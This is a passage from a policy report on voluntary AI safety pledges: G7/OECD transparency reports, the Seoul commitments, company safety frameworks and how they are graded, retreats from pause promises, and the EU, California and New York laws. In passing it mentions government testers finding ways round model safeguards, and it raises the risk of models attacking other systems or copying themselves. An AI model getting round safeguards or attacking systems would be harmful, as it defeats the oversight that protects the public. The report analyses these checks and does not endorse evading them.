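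### What the OECD and Brookings found

The OECD's September 2025 review, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 of the 25 reports because the other five came out later. The OECD's website now describes the review as an analysis of all 25.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results. Large technology companies concentrated on risks to society as a whole and described more advanced ways of testing for them. Developers of highly capable models reported capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, similar to those in safety frameworks. Companies that sell to consumers publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but few have adopted watermarks or similar tools. Organisations commonly work with governments and universities, and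 less often with civil society.

The OECD also found that investment in safety research was growing and that companies were doing more to manage incidents. The evidence for these trends is weak. The OECD relied on what 20 organisations chose to say about themselves, had not verified their reports, and had no earlier round for comparison.

Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the companies emphasized EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If a company designed its risk management to satisfy EU law and then described it in a G7 report, the G7 code would have prompted the description but not the risk management.

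For the Brookings assessment, published in January 2026, Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, interviewed people involved and collected 110 survey responses. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and similar channels, so the survey does not represent the whole industry.

A review of the public reports found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. The reports were also hard to compare because thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one concentrated on particular models, and ten mixed the two. The questionnaire was partly at fault, since many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" and could be answered with little more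 than a yes.

Bogen and colleagues also suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than others, even though they have the staff to give more, because they prefer to direct readers to documents they control. Anthropic's report fits this description. Microsoft's report is the longest and does not obviously fit it, although a long report can also be vague.

The main remedy Bogen and colleagues propose for the lack of verification is modest. Companies would state which parts of a report had been independently audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditors found. Bogen and colleagues also want governments and large customers to consider favouring companies with meaningful reports when they buy AI or choose partners. This would give developers a commercial reason to write better reports. They largely lack one now, because a vague report gets the same place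 on the OECD's list as a detailed one.

Ranking the reports would also reward detail. But when researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants argued that it would distort incentives and discourage companies from taking part. They have a point, because a company that admits to a failed test could score worse than one that keeps quiet. But Bogen and colleagues note that companies may also resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. A scoring system that gave credit for specific, checkable statements, including admissions of failure, would address much of the participants' objection.

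### Whether reporting changed any practice

Participants mostly describe internal benefits. Several told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Researchers from the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an OECD post about those interviews, many found the preparation as valuable as the published report.

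This is plausible, because no single department could answer all 39 questions. At Halden, for example, the security team and the lawyers might each assume that the other tells regulators about incidents, and the questionnaire could reveal that neither does. Fixing this would be an improvement, but outsiders would not see it. The interviews also cover only organisations that chose to report, which are the ones most likely to find the exercise worthwhile.

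Some companies also wanted to show governments that they were aligned with international norms or ready for future regulation, and others wanted to reassure business customers. Paula Goldman of Salesforce makes the commercial case in the title of her July 2026 post for the OECD, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

No company appears to have said publicly that it started, stopped or changed a particular safety practice because it had to report. Bogen and colleagues asked about this in their survey. Respondents whose organisations had reported could answer yes, maybe or no to whether the process had helped change internal policy, and could elaborate. The published assessment does not include a tally of the answers. A tally would still rest on companies' own accounts, but it would be better evidence than anything now public.

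Publishing these reports is a verifiable change in company conduct. Companies began publishing them after the code was adopted, anyone can read them, and the companies had no reason to answer these particular questions except that the G7 and the OECD had asked. The practices described in the reports, however, have been disclosed but not checked, and many of them probably existed before the questionnaire.

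### Version 2.0 and the reports of 2026

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers, and demonstrated it again at its own ministerial meeting on 2 June. According to the OECD (2026), version 2.0 is simpler, particularly to help small and medium-sized companies. It distinguishes between organisations that develop models, build applications and deploy them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

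Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, as Bogen and colleagues had recommended. This should make the reports easier to compare but not easier to verify, and the OECD still does not review or check their content.

The OECD originally set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next review. It published 31 reports together on 2 October and four more in November. The cut-off is now 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, so the full analysis has not been published yet.

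OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again, and Google appears to have as well. Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported for the first time. Meta, xAI and Nvidia are still not on the OECD's list. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first round had reported again by the end of November.

More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use the new version, but fewer than half of them had reported six months later. Mistral AI and Amazon were among those missing. Amazon's only report was by then more than a year old, which is a ground for delisting under the rules. Some drop-off was likely, because a report takes weeks of work across several departments and the pledge took very little, but this is still a poor result for a commitment that consists only of filling in a questionnaire.

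The host government seems to influence who takes part. No French organisation reported in 2025, but nine of the 31 reports published in October 2026 came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year. Japan, which started the process, supplied nine of the 25 reports in the first round. Governments can apparently persuade companies to report, at least in their own countries. Meta, xAI and Nvidia have not reported, though it is unclear whether the United States has tried to persuade them.

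The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, gives early results on agents from the second round. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they manage those risks over a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the model and the tools, data and other software an agent can reach. An agent's access largely determines how much damage it can do. For example, a model can delete a customer's files if it has the password to the server, but not if it only answers questions.

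These counts are more useful than the 2025 review's references to what "many" organisations do, and a later round of reports could show whether the count of eight has risen to 15. But they cover only what companies report, so the six organisations that described no specific practices for agents may have none or may have left them out of their reports.

Researchers can now also compare two reports from the same company. If OpenAI's 2026 answer on incidents contained a deadline that its 2025 answer lacked, that would be a sign of change. To attribute that change to the G7 code, researchers would still have to rule out the laws and security incidents of the intervening year as causes.

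## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, whereas none signed the G7 code. The South Korean and British governments hosted the summit in Seoul, which opened that day and followed the one at Bletchley in November 2023. At both summits, governments signed a declaration and companies made a promise alongside it.

At Bletchley, a group of governments and leading developers agreed informally that governments should help test new models before release, and at Seoul companies made a written pledge. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and that 27 countries and the EU signed a Ministerial Statement the next day. According to the UK government, countries agreed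 in the statement for the first time to develop shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI, such as help with building biological or chemical weapons.

The plan at Seoul was for governments to work out shared thresholds and for companies to set their own, with input from their home governments and in line with any relevant international agreements. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds, so each company has had to set its own without them. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the Paris declaration.

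### What the companies promised

The pledge has eight paragraphs grouped under three outcomes: companies manage risks effectively, are accountable for safety, and are transparent to outsiders. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

The commitments mainly concern risk management. A company must assess each frontier model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It must also describe how it will keep risks within the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If nothing can keep the risks below the thresholds, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

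Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, sets its threshold at a model that gives someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a known biological weapon. Its new model reaches that threshold in tests with the safeguards switched off. Halden adds filters and pays specialists to try to bypass them. If the specialists fail, Halden can release the model. If they keep succeeding and the engineers cannot find a fix, Halden has to hold the model back, even if a rival is about to launch a similar one. It may also have to stop training if it cannot protect the weights from theft.

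Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to withhold a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, which the 2023 White House pledge did not require. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below them.

For accountability, each company must assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep its promises. For transparency, it must report publicly on how it is keeping them, except for sensitive information, and should share more detail with trusted parties such as its home government. It must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess its models, so a company that involves no outsiders could meet this requirement by saying so.

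The companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit showing how they had done all this. The deadline makes the Seoul pledge much easier to check than the 2023 one.

### Twelve frameworks from 20 signatories

The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the last additions to 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

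METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of safety frameworks, keeps a public list of them. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published a framework, and the December edition counted the same 12. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, still lists Mistral and Z.ai as signatories without a framework.

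Three of the 12 frameworks are older than the pledge. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before Seoul. The approaching summit may have led Google DeepMind to publish sooner, but the pledge seems to have been modelled on what these companies were already doing, much as the White House pledge was.

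The other nine published theirs afterwards. Magic and Naver did so in the summer of 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon followed between 3 February 2025 and the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February. xAI had only a draft by then. It promised a final version within three months but did not publish it until August.

Five companies published within eight days, and the only obvious explanation is the deadline they had accepted, since customers and competitors had no reason to prefer the second week of February. This is good evidence that the pledge had an effect. Publishing a framework is therefore a verifiable change in conduct for most of these nine companies, though not for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The deadline had less effect on companies that missed it, since METR's count did not rise between March and December.

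### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework that omits core parts of the Seoul pledge. In December 2025, 18 months after the summit, METR found that nine of the 12 published frameworks set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six of the 20 signatories had a framework with all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

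OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold in an area such as biology. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Meta ties its thresholds to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This arguably leaves a gap, because once a rival has released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model is no longer the only way to carry out the attack.

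Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment. It concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Cohere argues that research on more speculative dangers, such as AI systems that copy themselves, is still immature. That is a defensible view of the evidence, but the pledge Cohere signed was specifically about severe risks and thresholds for them.

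### How outsiders grade the frameworks

The most detailed grading is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management. They scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process, with all four areas weighted equally. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

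Scores range from 0%, for no mention of the subject, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a loose one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, gave evidence about nine companies to seven outside experts, who awarded letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

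| Company | Framework first published | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks grade from the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% | C |
| Magic | Summer 2024 | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | Summer 2024 | 10% | Not graded |
| G42 | February 2025 | 24% | Not graded |
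| Meta | February 2025 | 21% | C- |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | 16% | Not graded |

The three frameworks that predate Seoul average 29% in the SaferAI study, and the nine that followed average about 16%. The companies that started early had more time to revise theirs, but the gap also suggests that the deadline was more effective at getting companies to publish frameworks than at ensuring their quality.

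Stelling and colleagues calculated what a framework would score if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 companies had adopted on each criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median of 18%. So a typical company could improve a great deal by copying provisions that others have already adopted, even if new standards take decades to develop, as they did in nuclear power.

None of the 12 companies committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling a chief risk officer, a position that banks routinely have.

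Like the scores for the White House pledge, these scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. This is a reason to treat G42's 24% with some caution.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar faults. They complained that few thresholds are quantitative, that OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's own safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, which makes the agreement between the two gradings less significant. The institute also has its own position on AI policy, and one of its indicators, outside the frameworks category, is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

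### Weaker promises to pause

Safety frameworks have changed how companies release models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and filters because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies acted under frameworks that predate the Seoul commitments. Adding a filter costs a company much less than holding back a model, and companies have since loosened their promises to hold models back.

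Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer dropping a commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of the policy without that commitment. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute described what remained as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing.

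Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps the same structure. Outsiders may therefore learn more about Anthropic's models than before, but have less assurance about what the company will do if the risks prove serious.

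Other companies besides Anthropic also weakened their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved differently, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided earlier commitments to pause, and that Meta had also retreated. In December 2025, METR had found conditions for halting in all four companies' frameworks. Either some of the frameworks changed after that, or the two organisations disagree about how firm the wording must be to count as a commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

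The argument for a conditional promise is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little. If Halden stops but a rival that cares less about safety doesn't, the dangerous model still appears a few months later, and Halden has lost revenue and influence it might have used to improve matters. The argument against it is that the promise was supposed to withstand competition, and if every developer will pause only when the others do, nobody pauses. Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies which measure risk against their competitors could all lower their standards together.

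Both arguments have merit, and together they suggest that a promise to pause needs the backing of either a law or an agreement among developers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But according to the Future of Life Institute, they would slow or pause only if several other developers, including some in China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The two companies did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

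It is less clear whether Anthropic broke the Seoul pledge. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its own commitments. The promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model has no exception for competition, so a conditional pause looks like a breach. But the signatories reserved the right to change their approach to all eight paragraphs, including the one with that promise, as long as they explained the change publicly, which Anthropic did. The pledge is hard to break because it allows this much revision, but that is a weakness of the pledge and doesn't justify Anthropic's change.

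In April 2026, two months after weakening its policy, Anthropic still kept its Mythos model from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company released a version with more safeguards to the public in June. Outsiders could see this costly decision, but they cannot infer from it what Anthropic would do if a close rival were about to launch, which is the situation the revised policy was written for.

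### Late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

The signatories also promised to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Developers usually do this in a model card or system card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In the meantime, people outside the company could use one of the world's most capable models but could not read the results of its safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

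The parliamentarians had a better case on the purpose of the pledge than on its wording. The pledge sets a deadline for frameworks but not for model reports, so Google could argue that publishing a report late did not break it. Calling the release "experimental" is a weaker defence, because a model's risks depend on who can use it, not on its label.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its draft framework to share the results of its evaluations, as Stelling and colleagues point out. A card appeared in August. That month xAI also published its final framework, without the specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds. xAI may have had good technical reasons to drop them, but it removed the line just after its own model had crossed it.

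OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was not a frontier model. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so OpenAI complied with the text, but it also decided for itself whether GPT-4.1 qualified.

### Testing by government institutes

Testing by government experts before release is the most plausible example of a real change in developers' conduct. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Before that, OpenAI had paid outside experts to test GPT-4, but no developer routinely gave unreleased models to a government laboratory.

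In April 2024, press reports suggested that most of the leading developers had still not given the British institute their newest models before launch. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

Access has since become deeper. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each said they had let the British institute test versions of their models with some safeguards removed, which show what a model can do if someone gets past its filters. The companies also shared internal information about how their safeguards work, so the testers didn't have to guess where the weak points might be. OpenAI reported that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said that one way around its safeguards was serious enough for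 it to restructure them.

These accounts come from the companies, but they describe an outsider with enough access to find a failure, and a company that changed its product as a result. A published framework cannot provide that. A developer concerned only with its reputation could have hired private testers, who would be easier to control. The Bletchley agreement and the institute that Britain created around it are therefore a plausible cause.

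The Seoul pledge probably contributed less. Under it, companies should consider, "as appropriate", the results of tests by the government of the country where they have their headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that country is the United States. The pledge does not oblige any of them to let the British institute test their models.

The most visible pre-release test of 2026 took place in the United States. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the limited preview of GPT-5.6 gave US officials time to assess the model's capabilities before the public could use it. But OpenAI had reason to fear export controls like those Anthropic faced, so the case is weak evidence that voluntary pledges work.

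The British institute has no such power behind it. A developer decides whether to give it a model, which version to provide, how long before launch to provide it, and what to do about the findings. If the institute recommended a delay, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute also has a reason to be tactful in public, since a company that disliked its reports could refuse it the next model. Auditors whom companies choose and pay have a more serious version of this problem, because taxpayers fund the institute.

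Outside testing is also limited by its timing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had finished only after the model had been widely used within the company. Such testing protects the public at launch but does little about earlier dangers, such as a model attacking other systems while employees are using it. OpenAI also said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. A government may therefore know a model well from its own tests and still not hear about serious incidents inside the company.

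### Chinese signatories and China's own pledge

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the pledge's creators had approached other Chinese developers before the summit, and that their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest. MLex (2025) noted that the British government's 7 February 2025 update to the list of signatories added more Chinese companies. The additions were 01.AI and MiniMax.

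By December 2025 none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which never signed. Signing has therefore made no visible difference to whether companies in China publish frameworks. Most signatories elsewhere did publish. They faced more pressure from investors, researchers and the press in countries where leading companies already had frameworks, which may have helped the pledge to work.

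In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, and be more transparent. Much of this resembles the good practices listed at Seoul, but a promise to publish thresholds and hold back a model that crossed them was not a central feature.

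Chinese companies also face binding rules, particularly on content and on registering services before public release, so a company without a framework may still be doing something about safety. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some safety research and some preparation for incidents. It gives the company a D- for frameworks even though Z.ai hasn't published one, while Mistral gets an F. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is also the only head of the nine companies to have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. But the institute's reviewers objected that Z.ai leaves the most extreme risks entirely to the government, which one reviewer called "complete passivity".

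### New Delhi and Dumfries House

Governments and companies again produced separate documents at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), 89 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration that covered skills, access to AI, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science and economic growth.

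Companies made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen.

Fortune (2026) describes the result as a pair of safety commitments, but neither concerns catastrophic risk. The companies agreed to use anonymised, aggregated data to improve understanding of how people use AI, and to strengthen evaluation of models in different languages and cultural settings. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) reports that the usage data should support policy on matters such as jobs. The evaluations could still make models safer, since a filter that blocks a request in English may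 miss it in Tamil.

New studies of how people use AI models would be weak evidence that the pledge on data had changed what companies do. Anthropic had been publishing such studies since early 2025, and OpenAI released a large one that September, so either company would be continuing an existing practice. Regular evaluations in Indian languages by a company that had never published any would be better evidence of a pledge's effect.

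The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are further from an agreement between states. King Charles brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House, in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, ran confidential talks over the following months. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisations whose staff contributed. Academics, charities and people from government also took part, but no government adopted the principles.

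The ten principles reported in Constantin's *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describe AI as an engine of human progress. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for "prudence at the frontier", and for benefits and burdens to be shared fairly. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

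The foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcomed them and said that those building AI have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". To hold OpenAI to that, an outsider would need to know what level of risk would make the company slow down. The thresholds called for at Seoul were supposed to specify that level.

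## Laws that turned the pledges into duties

A developer that signed at Seoul could publish its safety framework late, or weaken it afterwards, without breaking any law. The European Union and California have since given the largest developers a legal duty to have a framework and follow it, and New York will do the same in January 2027. The three laws differ most in who can read the framework and in the penalties for ignoring it.

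| | EU AI Act and its code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers offering a model in the EU with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Same tests as California |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | The public | The public |
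| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| In force | August 2025, with penalties from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through the AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

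Operations are the individual calculations that go into training a model. Counting them is a crude way to decide who is covered, because better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. California has allowed for this by letting its technology department advise the legislature to redefine which companies the law covers, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

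### How the EU's voluntary code works

EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed at Seoul, so the Act did not copy their pledge. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model, which can do a wide range of tasks, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, roughly frontier models, Article 55 adds duties to test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

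The requirement for a safety framework comes not from the Act itself but from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Act required the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to take "international approaches" into account when arranging for such codes to be written. By the time the code was published, most leading developers had their own frameworks, many of them published to meet the Seoul deadline, and the code calls for very similar ones.

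Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, plans a model that will pass 10²⁵ operations. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. If it has signed the code, it then has four weeks to write its framework and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of finishing it. Before launch it must send a report on the model, with the test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It must normally bring in outside evaluators. If the risk is unacceptable by Halden's own criteria, it must not go ahead.

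That last rule is close to the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model. Halden still writes the criteria, but a regulator now reads them and can object. The public sees less, because Halden has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral AI, for example, signed the code but had published no framework by June 2026. It may have given one to the AI Office without outsiders knowing.

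Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply to every provider. A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies, while one that does not sign has to show the Commission in some other adequate way and can expect more questions.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had all signed by the time the duties began on 2 August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to find its own way to meet the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign at all. It argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the Commission's list that month. (The figure of more than 180 signatories that Xinhua reports belongs to a separate code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

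### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

For a year the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to fix a problem or take the model off the market, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

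The fines are large enough to matter. If OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13 billion, as the press estimated, a 3% fine would be $390 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Its author, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. A company can be fined just for ignoring such a request or giving a misleading answer.

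The office has also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers, and businesses that build on someone else's model, and appointed a scientific adviser to support testing. It has not named the companies it wrote to. No fine or formal finding against a frontier developer has become public, so outsiders can confirm that enforcement has started but not that any company has changed a model because of it.

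### California's duty to keep a published promise

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the clearest case of a pledge becoming law. The legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or fully enough. The act requires developers above the size threshold to publish such frameworks.

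A large developer must publish its framework, follow it and review it every year. According to Brookings, the framework must cover cybersecurity for unreleased weights, internal governance and incident response, among other things. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks or how the company manages them.

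Another duty concerns the danger from models that a developer uses internally, which testing at launch comes too late to address. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are confidential.

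O'Melveny, a law firm, notes that only large developers face the penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose Halden is now large enough to face them, and its framework promises three weeks of testing by outside biologists before every launch. A customer offers $40 million for immediate access, as the telecoms company once did, and this time Halden cuts the testing to one week. That would only have broken a promise under the Seoul pledges, but it now breaks California law. The maximum penalty for one violation is 2.5% of the sale.

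Halden could also avoid the penalty by first rewriting its framework to promise "appropriate" testing by biologists. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law would not prevent the change.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, removing the ban on release and cutting the penalties by nine-tenths. New York's 72-hour limit for reporting incidents is still stricter than California's, and the state is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither state requires developers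 to make the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model, but a company that includes the promise in its own framework has to follow it.

### What developers did when the duties began

On 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and said it was doing so for the California law. The timing and stated purpose make it plain that the law prompted the publication. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, and two months later it dropped that policy's unconditional promise to pause. This did not change the framework it had written for the law. Having two documents lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in the one that is harder to enforce.

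A related California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bahrad Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted theirs, while xAI sued to block the law. The summaries are high-level, but companies had become more secretive about training data in the years before the law, so these disclosures are also good evidence that a legal duty changed what companies do.

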